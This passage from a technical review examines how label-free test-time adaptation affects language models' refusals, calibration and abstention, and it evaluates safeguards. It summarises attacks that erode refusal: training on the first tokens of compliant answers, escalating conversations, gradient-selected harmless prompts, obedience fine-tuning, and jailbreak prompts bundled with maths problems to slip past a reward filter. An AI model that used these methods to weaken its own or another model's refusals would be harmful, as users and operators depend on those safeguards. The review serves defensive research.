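| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6 → 100.0 | 21.7 → 21.7 | 42.2 → 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.7 → 98.7 | 36.1 → 41.0 | 66.3 → 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.8 → 99.9 | 43.4 → 47.2 | 77.6 → 78.6 |

Shen and colleagues also trained two of the models with other rewards. Random rewards barely changed the results, and rewarding high entropy made both models easier to jailbreak. The improvement therefore came from rewarding confidence rather than from the extra training itself.

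Shen and colleagues helped to preserve the models' abilities by penalising movement away from the original model and stopping after 30 steps. With a penalty a tenth as strong, Llama 3.1 8B resisted slightly more attacks, but its score on a general reasoning test fell by 5.6 points. Longer training made the models refuse some harmless questions, and their mathematics scores declined. Khattar and colleagues used no penalty and trained for 350 steps, which may have contributed to their models' loss of ability. The comparison is rough, because Shen and colleagues trained on safety prompts alone and used a different reward. They also trained before deployment, so their results don't show what would happen if the model kept learning from users.

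### When the changes persist

Khattar and colleagues kept every update for the rest of the run. Over 350 steps, the model trained on each of the roughly 50 harmful requests about 21 times. With episodic updates, each request would have affected only the model's answer to that request.

Persistent updates also affect later answers. If all users share one adapter, harmful requests from a few could make the model refuse other users' harmless questions or answer their mathematics questions incorrectly.

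The size of this effect would depend on the traffic. Few public assistants receive three harmful requests in every eight messages, and in the runs with the number extractor, smaller proportions of harmful requests affected refusal less. But a persistent adapter may train on far more than 350 batches, and small changes in the same direction can accumulate.

Such accumulation occurs in ordinary fine-tuning. *SafeAnchor* (2026) reports that a Llama 2 chat model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then to 61.5 and 43.6, over three successive rounds of LoRA training, each in a different specialist subject. Changing the order of the subjects made little difference. The training used labels, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about test-time adaptation, but a test after the first round alone would have missed most of the damage.

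Khattar and colleagues took the harmful prompts in their mixed stream from fixed collections. But 2026 studies by Antonelli and colleagues and by Feng and colleagues found that users can substantially weaken a model's refusals by choosing the inputs it adapts on.

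## Testing confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A model can lose calibration without making more errors. Refusal and accuracy tests don't detect this, because only the model's confidence in its answers has changed. An operator who uses confidence to decide which answers to show, or which to pass to a person, needs a separate calibration test.

### Calibration error and selective answering

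The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts $N$ answers by confidence into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

With selective answering, the product shows an answer only if the model's confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise shows "I don't know". In this invented example, a model gives the same 100 answers before and after adaptation:

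| Answers | Right | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 95% | 99% |
| 40 | 25 | 65% | 94% |
| 20 | 7 | 40% | 89% |
| All 100 | 70 | 72% | 95% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 2 to 25 percentage points. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the product originally showed 40 of 100 answers, of which 2 were wrong. After adaptation it shows all 100, and 30 are wrong. An 80% threshold makes sense when a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one gains. Under that scoring, the product falls from 30 points to −50, although the model's accuracy across all 100 answers is unchanged.

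The three groups are still in the same order, so a threshold of 95% would restore the old behaviour, but the operator needs labelled answers to find that number. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, distinguish two properties of confidence. Temperature is its overall level, which an operator can correct by dividing all the logits by one number. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and rescaling generally can't repair it. AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In the table it is 0.79 before and after.

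### Why confidence-seeking updates threaten calibration

Suppose an operator uses the agreement among a model's samples as its confidence. The most common answer is right on 60% of questions, and on average 60% of the samples agree with it, so confidence matches accuracy overall. TTRL then drives agreement towards 100% without changing which answer is most common. Once agreement reaches 100%, accuracy is still 60%, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 40 points. No confidence threshold can then separate right answers from wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence.

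This derivation assumes that training on one question does not improve the answers to others. When it does, the gap is smaller. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers some support from a real run. It reports that the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat between steps 8 and 20 of majority-vote training, while the votes became steadily more concentrated.

Certainty rewards create the same pressure more directly, because they reward confidence itself. Researchers justify these rewards partly on the grounds that the starting model is well calibrated. Chen and colleagues, in their work on self-questioning models, cite several studies that found pre-trained models calibrated well enough for their confidence to serve as a training signal. But if each update makes confidence a less accurate guide to correctness, the next update relies on a worse signal.

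Training a model on its own output does not always make it more confident. Sumit and colleagues point out that if a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_W}\left[\nabla_W \log p_W(y)\right] = \nabla_W \sum_y p_W(y) = 0.$$

Training on a sampled answer makes that answer more probable, and on average these effects cancel out. Voting stops them from cancelling because it rewards only the winning answer. This argument doesn't apply to input-perplexity learning, which doesn't use the model's answers.

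### "I don't know" in a vote

Suppose a model answers a question with "I don't know" 30% of the time, with one guess 40% of the time, and with various other guesses the rest of the time. The most common guess wins the vote, and "I don't know" gets no reward. By the sharpening formula with $\beta = 1$, the share of "I don't know" answers falls to 18% after one full update and 8% after two, whether the winning guess is right or wrong.

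"I don't know" earns a reward only if it is the most common answer. Like a stock refusal, it can win with a minority of the samples when the guesses are scattered. Rewarding it is often appropriate then, because scattered guesses often mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. But if the model keeps repeating the same wrong guess, that guess can outnumber "I don't know" and earn the reward instead. Software that extracts only numbers may not count "I don't know" as an answer.

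Correct labels alone don't solve the problem. *KARL* (2026) reports that a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else entirely suppresses abstention. Under this reward, a guess sometimes earns a point, but "I don't know" never does. Penalising wrong answers is the obvious remedy. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on grade-school mathematics with such a penalty and a reward of 0 for "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time, so at a penalty of 2.34, always answering would earn the same average reward as always abstaining.

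| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems on which the model abstained after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 6% |
| 9.4 | at least 99% (both runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems. Training with the highest penalty made it abstain even on problems it had previously solved in all eight attempts. It had learned one policy for the whole set instead of judging each problem separately.

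GRPO's scaling may contribute to this. As *KARL* points out, when a group of samples contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a positive advantage even if their reward is only slightly higher. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds, however, that moderate rewards for abstaining can cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But all these rewards require the correct answers, which label-free adaptation doesn't have.

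### Calibration in adapted image models

Researchers have measured the rise in overconfidence many times in image models. *C-TPT* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP before and after test-time prompt tuning (TPT). TPT is closely related to weight adaptation, but it keeps CLIP's weights fixed and instead takes one entropy-minimising step per image on the vectors representing the words "a photo of a". Averaged over 11 datasets, TPT raised accuracy from 63.7% to 65.0% and expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.4 to 11.6 points.

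Most of this damage does not come from changed answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, examined only pictures where CLIP gave the same answer before and after adaptation. These made up 61% to 90% of a set of difficult photographs, depending on the method. Accuracy on these pictures could not change, but confidence rose by 9 to 30 points and ECE by 9 to 20. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) likewise finds that entropy minimisation lowers the entropy of both right and wrong predictions, as the two-class slope formula predicts.

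Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, compared classifiers on ImageNet-C at the highest corruption severity. They reset Tent after each type of corruption and MEMO after each image, and never reset the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent, then expected calibration error (ECE) in points.

| | ResNet-50, batch norm | ViT |
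|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 17.9 / 12.6 | 39.8 / 7.5 |
| Recomputed $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 33.7 / 2.7 | not tested |
| Tent | 43.1 / 8.5 | 53.9 / 8.8 |
| MEMO | 23.1 / 19.5 | 45.6 / 35.6 |
| CoTTA | 38.8 / 29.3 | 50.5 / 27.6 |
| SAR | 44.0 / 10.3 | 58.2 / 9.3 |
| EATA | 48.4 / 14.3 | 62.6 / 14.6 |
| EATA-C | 49.5 / 5.7 | 66.7 / 5.1 |

Tent's entropy steps probably worsened calibration on the ResNet-50. Tent as a whole reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.6 to 8.5, but it also recomputes the averages in the normalisation layers, and that step alone reduces ECE to 2.7. MEMO raised accuracy on both networks but had the highest ECE of any method on the ViT. This is a concern for operators who plan to rely on episodic updates, because resetting the model after each input protects later answers but does not correct its confidence in the current one.

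The damage can also build up. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that Tent tripled the calibration error on small images with added noise, and that the error rose steadily throughout the updates.

### The few measurements in language models

Very few studies have directly measured calibration after plain TTRL, entropy rewards or input-perplexity learning, or tested whether adapted models invent more facts or stop abstaining on unanswerable questions. The closest evidence comes from related kinds of training.

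Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and fine-tuned it on its own answers, without voting or filtering, for five rounds. They then tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy and AUROC barely changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7% and from 0.711 to 0.704. Relative to a calibrated start, confidence ended 4.9 points too high. The damage was worst among the most confident fifth of answers, which a selective system would rely on most, where accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

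The original model was already 96% confident on average, which left little room for confidence to rise, and adaptation changed its uncorrected ECE by only about 1.5 points. Sumit and colleagues therefore fitted a temperature to the original model, then measured drift from that baseline. Operators who start from an overconfident model should do the same.

Most of the sharpening came from fitting each answer twice, and the rest from a common sampling setting that leaves out unlikely tokens. Without either, the entropy of the model's generated answers stayed flat, though this was a single run. Its multiple-choice confidence still drifted until it was 7.3 points too low. A tester should therefore measure the kind of confidence the product uses, whether a token probability, agreement among samples or a figure the model writes out.

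*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward harms calibration, even when the labels are correct. TTRL uses the same kind of reward with less reliable labels, so it is unlikely to do better. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that after GRPO with correct labels, Llama 3.1 8B gave all its answers higher probabilities and the gap between right and wrong ones narrowed, which is a loss of discrimination as well as a shift in temperature.

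Adaptation can improve calibration when the update rule aims for it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, extend TTRL by having the model write out a confidence $c$ with each answer. The usual reward for matching the majority trains the reasoning and the answer. A second reward, $-(c - q)^2$, trains only the confidence tokens, where $q$ is the share of samples that gave the same answer. These are their results for Qwen3-8B:

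| | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.4 → 89.0 | 18.3 → 13.1 | 0.72 → 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.7 → 30.8 | 75.3 → 12.0 | 0.64 → 0.88 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 9.6 → 14.8 | 87.3 → 19.0 | 0.62 → 0.75 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.2 → 3.5 | 90.6 → 35.2 | 0.56 → 0.62 |

The model was very badly calibrated to begin with. On SimpleQA it was about 93% confident and 2% right, so always stating 5% confidence would have brought ECE below 3 points. The AUROC gains are more impressive, because a constant confidence can't produce them. The comparison is with the frozen model, so we can't tell from it how much harm the majority reward would do alone.

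Zhang and colleagues warn that the majority reward pushes $q$ upwards, which raises the target for confidence, until the model gives one wrong answer with confidence near 100%. To slow this down, they take the targets from a stored average of earlier votes. They also prove that their objective differs from the ideal one by at most twice the average gap between $q$ and the true probability of being right. In the 60% example that gap ends at 0.4, so the bound is 0.8. The quantity it limits can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound guarantees very little.

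In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether its answer is correct and train it on the probability it assigns to "True", rather than on agreement. This probability is better calibrated than the confidence the model states. The training reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 56% to 78% in four small models and needed only 6% to 26% of the incoming questions.

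### Rescaling the confidence

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number $T$, which the operator normally chooses using labelled data. It leaves the answers unchanged. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), setting $T = 2.5$ largely fixed the calibration of an assistant trained on human feedback, though the paper warns that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature scaling can't fix.

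A temperature $T$ chosen before adaptation becomes outdated as the model changes. Sumit and colleagues updated it without labels by choosing $T$ in each round so that the model's average entropy matched that of the calibrated original. For all but one of their training variants, this brought ECE within 1 point of the result of refitting $T$ on labels. In a variant that had become underconfident, for example, ECE fell from 14.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 9.1 when they used labels.

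Jiang and colleagues apply a similar idea to each input separately. They run a frozen copy of the model and the adapted model on the same image. If the adapted prediction has lower entropy, they choose the smallest temperature $T$ that restores the frozen entropy, and otherwise they change nothing. With two classes, if the frozen model is 73% sure and the adapted one 88%, $T = 2$ returns the confidence to 73%. If adaptation has changed the answer, they keep the new answer but with the frozen model's level of confidence. The table shows average ECE on four variants of ImageNet, where frozen CLIP scored 5.0. The temperature in the middle column came from labelled data.

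| Adaptation method | No correction | One fixed temperature | Frozen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 12.1 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| TPS | 28.5 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| TDA | 10.9 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| DPE | 22.4 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| DLAE | 21.5 | 10.3 | 6.7 |

The frozen copy gave the best average calibration for every method, but it never quite matched frozen CLIP's own. It can also make calibration worse. On Caltech101, a set of everyday objects, CLIP was underconfident to begin with. Adaptation with DPE corrected this and cut ECE from 5.1 to 1.7 points, but the frozen copy raised it to 5.4.

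Restoring the frozen model's level of confidence is more dangerous when adaptation has ruined the model's accuracy, because its answers then look as trustworthy as before. An operator who uses this remedy still has to check accuracy on questions with known answers.

### Changing the update rule

Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *COME*, give entropy minimisation a way to express ignorance. For $K$ classes with logits $f_k$, their method assigns each class a belief $b_k$ and leaves the rest, $u$, for "I do not know":

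$$b_k = \frac{e^{f_k} - 1}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}.$$

It then minimises the entropy of all $K + 1$ values, so the network can also lower the loss by putting most of the weight on "I don't know". The software treats the overall size of the logits as constant when it calculates the gradient, so the gradient doesn't directly push them to grow.

One test of this used a stream in which half the pictures showed objects outside the network's list of classes. To catch 95% of the wrong answers and unknown objects with a confidence threshold, an operator would have had to reject 66.3% of the frozen network's right answers. The figure was 68.3% with Tent and 61.6% with Tent and COME combined. Adding COME helped, but a system that rejects most of its right answers is still poor at choosing when to answer.

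Most of the benefit comes from controlling the logits. In a separate test without unknown objects, that step alone raised Tent's average accuracy from 52.8% to 60.9%, while the "I do not know" option alone left it at 52.7%. Adding the option to logit control raised accuracy on the worst kind of damage from 25.5% to 51.7%.

EATA-C, the calibrated version of EATA in the table above, compares the full network with a copy that skips some layers at random. It raises confidence when the two agree on the class and lowers it when they disagree. Its ECE on the ViT was 5.1 points, compared with 14.6 for EATA and 7.5 for the frozen model. C-TPT adds a term to the prompt-tuning loss that spreads out CLIP's representations of the class names. Yoon and colleagues chose this term because they found that prompts that spread these representations further apart tended to be better calibrated. C-TPT cut TPT's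 ECE from 11.6 to 5.1 points and kept nearly all of TPT's accuracy gain.

An operator with some labelled questions can also use them to reduce reward errors. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that most reward errors in TTRL are wrong answers that earn a reward. They trained a separate model on labelled examples to recognise such cases, froze it, and used it to correct the rewards during adaptation. This should reduce the pressure towards confident mistakes, though the method is mainly meant to improve accuracy.

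### How the evidence compares with that for refusal

In theory, updates that optimise for confidence should make a model overconfident, and in image models they usually do, across many methods and datasets. Most exceptions involve models that were badly calibrated before the updates. Refusal, by contrast, grew stronger in some tests and weaker in others.

Most of the calibration studies tested image models that choose from a fixed list of classes, whereas the refusal studies tested language models with the update rules that an operator might use. The calibration results are a good reason to expect overconfidence after TTRL or a certainty reward, but a poor guide to how large it would be. There is no clear prediction or direct measurement of how input-perplexity learning affects confidence.

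Miscalibration is easier to repair than a lost willingness to say "I don't know". An operator can rescale a model's numerical confidence without changing its weights, but rescaling won't make the model say "I don't know" again. To detect this loss, an operator could ask the adapted model and a frozen control about people and books that don't exist, mixed with questions that both can answer, and count how often each model abstains.

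## Is refusal more fragile than other behaviour?

Refusal is especially fragile if an update degrades it more than comparable behaviour that the update also doesn't target, such as formatting, factual recall or politeness. Weaker refusal alone doesn't prove this, because the update may have changed the model's other behaviour just as much. There seems to be no published comparison of this kind for test-time adaptation. Most of the relevant evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning. It suggests that refusal breaks easily when models are trained against it, but not that refusal degrades before other behaviour whenever the weights change.

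### Choosing a scale and a comparison

Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests and uses bullet points in 70% of its answers, and an update lowers the log-odds of both by 1. Refusal falls by about 3 points and the use of bullet points by 24, so formatting looks more fragile. But failures to refuse become 2.6 times as common, while answers without bullet points become only 1.8 times as common, which makes refusal look more fragile. Comparing the log-odds themselves avoids this problem. If $r$ is the refusal rate and $c$ the rate of the other behaviour, with 0 for before the update and 1 for after it, the excess fragility of refusal is

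$$F = \left[\log\frac{r_0}{1-r_0} - \log\frac{r_1}{1-r_1}\right] - \left[\log\frac{c_0}{1-c_0} - \log\frac{c_1}{1-c_1}\right].$$

$F$ is zero in the example, and it is positive when refusal loses more.

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested seven models on 28 benchmarks before and after ordinary post-training, and refusal was neither the most nor the least stable behaviour. With DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the Llama models' refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% relative to its starting level. Their reasoning score fell by only 1.2%, but multilingual accuracy fell by about 9% in some models. The Qwen models lost 1.1% on refusal and 5.3% on tool use.

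These are relative changes, which can understate a loss of safety. If a model refused 90% of unsafe requests, a 7.1% relative fall in its refusal rate would raise the share it fulfils from 10% to 16%.

The choice of comparison also matters, because refusal could look more fragile than factual recall but less fragile than formatting. When Thede and colleagues trained Llama models on example answers instead, the use of bullets, tables and emojis fell by 41%, while the score for knowledge and skills fell by only 4%.

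### Harmless data that teaches compliance

The classic evidence that harmless data can weaken refusal comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues' (2023) *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models on public datasets of everyday instructions and answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions. The table shows the percentage of answers that received the worst score on a five-point harmfulness scale, before and after one pass through the data.

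| | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 → 31.8 | 4.5 → 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3 → 16.1 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson studied which harmless examples were responsible. According to Feng and colleagues' summary of that work, choosing harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resemble those of harmful ones can substantially increase harmful compliance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a similar idea to search for harmless prompts that cause damage.

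How much benign fine-tuning weakens refusal depends heavily on the type of data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted refusal as weakened if a model fulfilled at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. Among the LoRA versions of their seven main models, training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. Training for the same number of steps on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly changed refusal by only a few points, except that OLMo 2 13B fulfilled 23 to 35 points more of the harmful requests after training on mathematics.

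A likely explanation is that training on instruction data makes a model more compliant in general. Every example pairs an instruction with an answer that carries it out, so a gradient step makes the model more likely to carry out instructions. Qi and colleagues tested an extreme version by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten conversations in which the model calls itself an "absolutely obedient agent" and performs harmless tasks. After ten passes, the share of its answers that received the worst score rose from 0% to 87.3%. Both measurements used the same system prompt, which demanded obedience.

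Such training teaches the model to comply rather than refuse. The results therefore show that refusal weakens when training pushes against it, which is a weaker claim than that refusal is more fragile than other behaviour. Training on mathematics and medical questions is closer to a neutral update, and it usually left refusal unchanged.

Label-free rules apply this pressure less directly. Input-perplexity learning does not train on answers, and TTRL rewards compliance only if the majority vote selects a compliant answer.

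### The first words of an answer

In a later paper, Qi and colleagues (2025) describe safety training as shallow because it mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that begins an answer with "Sure, here is" tends to continue complying. A small change in the probability of the opening words could therefore turn a refusal into a harmful answer, whereas a slightly less polite opening would have no such consequence.

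In one attack, Antonelli and colleagues trained the model on the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant answer to the request, stopping before any harmful content. After five steps, ASR@10 was 96% for Qwen3 32B and 92% for Llama 3 70B, compared with 2% and 4% after training on the request alone. The large models' refusals were therefore easy to break with the right training text, but this attack also trains the model directly against refusing.

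Cao and colleagues looked for the same weak point after harmless fine-tuning. On the original model, they trained a probe (a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They applied the unchanged probe to each fine-tuned version at two positions, the end of the request and the last token before the answer. As a control, they used a second probe trained to tell long requests from short ones. The table gives the median separation between the two classes as a share of the separation in the original model.

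| | End of request, refusal kept | End of request, refusal weakened | Just before answer, refusal kept | Just before answer, refusal weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Long or short | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.58 |

At the end of the request, the models separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before adaptation. But just before the answer, their representations of harmful requests moved towards those of harmless ones. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation just before the answer had already halved after 25 of 200 steps, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

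The length signal, used as a control, is the most useful part of this experiment for judging whether refusal is especially fragile. It faded in every fine-tuned model at that position, so fine-tuning disturbs more there than refusal. The harmfulness signal held up better than the length signal where refusal survived, and worse where refusal weakened. However, sorting the models by whether refusal weakened partly produces that last result. Cao and colleagues also don't claim that the change in the harmfulness signal caused the change in behaviour.

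### A few internal components

Refusal might also be fragile because it depends on a small part of the network. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites similar findings. Chao Huang and colleagues traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads, Jianhui Chen and colleagues attributed over 90% of the safety effect to about 5% of neurons, and Kazemi, Chegini and Safi bypassed safety behaviour through a single neuron.

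Concentration clearly helps someone who can find and edit the right component. It is less clear that it makes refusal vulnerable to an update with no such aim. Suppose an update moves every weight by $\eta$ in a random direction, up or down. To first order, the change in the log-probability of a refusal has a variance of

$$\eta^2 \sum_i g_i^2,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to weight $i$. One weight with a gradient of 1 gives the same variance as 10,000 weights with gradients of 0.01. What matters is the total sensitivity, not how few weights carry it. Real updates are not random, so concentration could still matter if they happen to act on the same components.

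Nguyen and colleagues found that which parts of a model most affect refusal also depends on how the developer trains it to refuse. They trained three base models using three methods: imitating example answers, imitating answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, one attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, and it worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, a late MLP layer that promoted refusal had the largest effect, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLP layers. In Gemma 2 9B, plain imitation and ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly. The next table gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, then the percentage of harmless XSTest requests refused.

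| | Plain imitation | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 / 59.6 | 45.3 / 42.8 | 21.8 / 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.2 / 36.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 | 3.4 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.3 / 62.4 | 36.6 / 24.0 | 18.8 / 32.0 |

ORPO resisted these attacks best in all three models, though it refused about a third of the harmless requests. The training data may explain part of its advantage. ORPO requires pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts built from a safety collection, while the other methods used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. They tested jailbreaks and direct changes to the activations but not later weight updates, so it is still unknown which method's refusals best survive adaptation.

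Their changes to the activations suggest the answer will vary between models. Pushing Llama's activations towards refusal cut its score on a knowledge test from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger push cut it to zero (the figures are for plain imitation). In Gemma, the same kind of push left the score at 53% to 55%. Refusal and knowledge seem to share more of the network in Llama, so an update that disturbed one would probably disturb the other, while in Gemma refusal could more easily change without affecting knowledge.

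### Ordinary forgetting

Nothing in a label-free update rule protects refusal, table formatting or recall of facts such as the capital of Mongolia. If refusal erodes only through ordinary forgetting, it should decline about as much as other unprotected behaviour, and $F$ should be near zero. The broad drift that Thede and colleagues measured fits this explanation.

The probe results rule out the simplest form of forgetting, in which the model can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, one Ministral model fulfilled 91.7% of harmful requests, yet its activations at the end of the request still separated them from harmless ones. The distinction did weaken somewhat, since the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the original separation on requests from other collections. A model may also keep the distinction but lose the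 learned behaviour of refusing harmful requests.

Training on Alpaca weakened refusal, but training on mathematics usually did not, even though both runs used the same learning rate and the same number of examples and steps. The compliance explanation accounts for this difference, which forgetting cannot easily explain. The first-words explanation accounts for where the change appears. The two explanations fit together well, because instruction data teaches a model to begin answering at once.

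### Evidence against general fragility

Refusal does not seem to be generally fragile. If it were, almost any update of reasonable size should weaken it, but TTRL on mathematics alone left it roughly unchanged or stronger. The two largest models also barely changed when they adapted to plainly worded harmful requests, although their updates were small. When Khattar and colleagues added harmful prompts to the mathematics, mathematical accuracy fell while refusal mostly grew stronger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if refusal were especially fragile.

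Feng and colleagues provide the best evidence that the damage can be narrow. Their attack trains the model on the escalating messages themselves, which share the subject of the final request. For comparison, they kept the conversation the same but trained the model on harmful messages about another subject. The figures are ASR@10 over 100 conversations, in per cent.

| | Frozen control | Trained on harmful text, same subject | Trained on harmful text, other subject |
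|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 67 | 85 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69 | 85 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 51 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 19 | 43 | 21 |

Training on the same subject raised ASR@10 by an average of 22 points, and training on another subject raised it by 4.5. With one answer per request, the average rise from training on another subject was close to zero.

They also removed the conversation and gave the adapted Qwen3 8B only the final requests. It fulfilled 8% of the requests from the subject it had adapted to and 2.1% of those from the other 99 sessions, compared with 1% before adaptation. So the update mostly taught the model to help with one subject rather than weakening its refusals in general.

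However, the spillover to other subjects is not negligible. On the log-odds scale, refusal fell by about 2.2 for the model's own subject and by 0.75 for the others, roughly a third as much. This estimate is rough because the 1% starting rate represents only one request. The 2.1% success rate for the other subjects is also based on one answer per request. Ten attempts raised the rate for the model's own subject from 8% to 35%, but there is no matching figure for the others.

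### An experiment that would decide the question

A researcher could answer this question by measuring $F$ directly. The first step is to find four sets of prompts on which the frozen model behaves as intended equally often, say 90% of the time: harmful requests it should refuse, questions that test its recall of facts, questions it should answer courteously and tasks that call for a particular format. The rates for individual prompts should also have a similar spread in each set, because borderline behaviour changes more easily.

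The model would then adapt to streams that contain none of these prompts and favour none of the behaviours. The researcher would repeat this for each update rule with perhaps 20 different streams, since one stream gives only one update. With 500 prompts per behaviour, the standard error of $F$ for a single stream would be about 0.3, ignoring any gain from pairing the answers. A loss of that size would lower refusal from 90% to 87%.

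A second set of runs would replace each update with random noise of the same size in the same adapter. If refusal still degraded more than the other behaviours, it would be fragile in itself. If it degraded more only after real updates, something in the text or the update rule must be weakening refusal in particular.

Three further experiments could separate the causes. The first would test the role of the opening words by having the frozen model write the first ten tokens of each answer and the adapted model continue. If most refusals returned, the damage would lie in the opening. The second would test the role of particular components by keeping the parts that carry refusal fixed during adaptation and, in a control run, fixing an equal number of other parts. The third would test whether training rewards compliance by comparing adaptation on a stream of instructions with answers to adaptation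 on the same instructions alone. If refusal fell more with the answers included, that would support this explanation, provided that the updates were equally large.

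## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

A provider can control what the model learns from, limit how far an update moves the weights, or check the model's behaviour afterwards. Researchers have tested only a few such safeguards on refusal in models that adapt without labels. One of these safeguards caught every attack in its original test but failed to catch any in the next test.

### Screening the text before the update

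The simplest safeguard keeps harmful text out of the updates. Feng and colleagues tested it with Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier from Alibaba, on their 100 attack conversations. The classifier labelled each of the first eleven user messages separately, and the software ended the session at the first unsafe one. This stopped all 100 conversations before the final harmful request.

The first flag came at message 6.6 on average, so the model had usually trained on five or six messages before it. The software in this experiment discards the adapter when the session ends, which also ends the damage, but those updates would remain in an adapter that all users share. A provider with a shared adapter could wait until each conversation ends and train on it only if the classifier flagged nothing. That rule would have blocked every update from these 100 attacks, but it doesn't suit a service that has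 to adapt during the conversation.

Feng and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for harmless chats with this screen, and a classifier that flagged every message would also have caught all 100 attacks. Even a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless messages would flag 5.8% of harmless twelve-message chats at least once. Ending all those chats would annoy users, but skipping an update would barely affect them. A provider can therefore block updates on weaker suspicion than it needs to block answers.

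Skipping updates should remove most of the added risk, because the attack messages did little extra harm when the model answered them but trained on harmless text instead. The same screen could also stop a model from training on a plainly worded harmful request before answering it.

A content screen would likely miss harmless-looking prompts like those that Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected using the prompts' gradients. Attackers can also word their messages to get past a known classifier, though Feng and colleagues did not try this in their attack.

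### Filtering the reward

One filter for TTRL withholds the reward when the winning answer is not a number. It worked for the smallest Qwen model when jailbreak prompts and mathematics problems arrived separately. Khattar and colleagues found that it failed for both Qwen models when each prompt combined a jailbreak with a mathematics problem and told the model that it would get no reward unless it answered both.

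Suppose 40 of 64 answers fulfil the harmful request and answer "12" to the maths problem, while the other 24 refuse everything. The winning label is a number, so the filter lets the update through. If the model trains on all 64 answers, each of the 40 gets an advantage of +0.77 and each refusal gets −1.29. The reward applies to the whole answer, including the harmful half.

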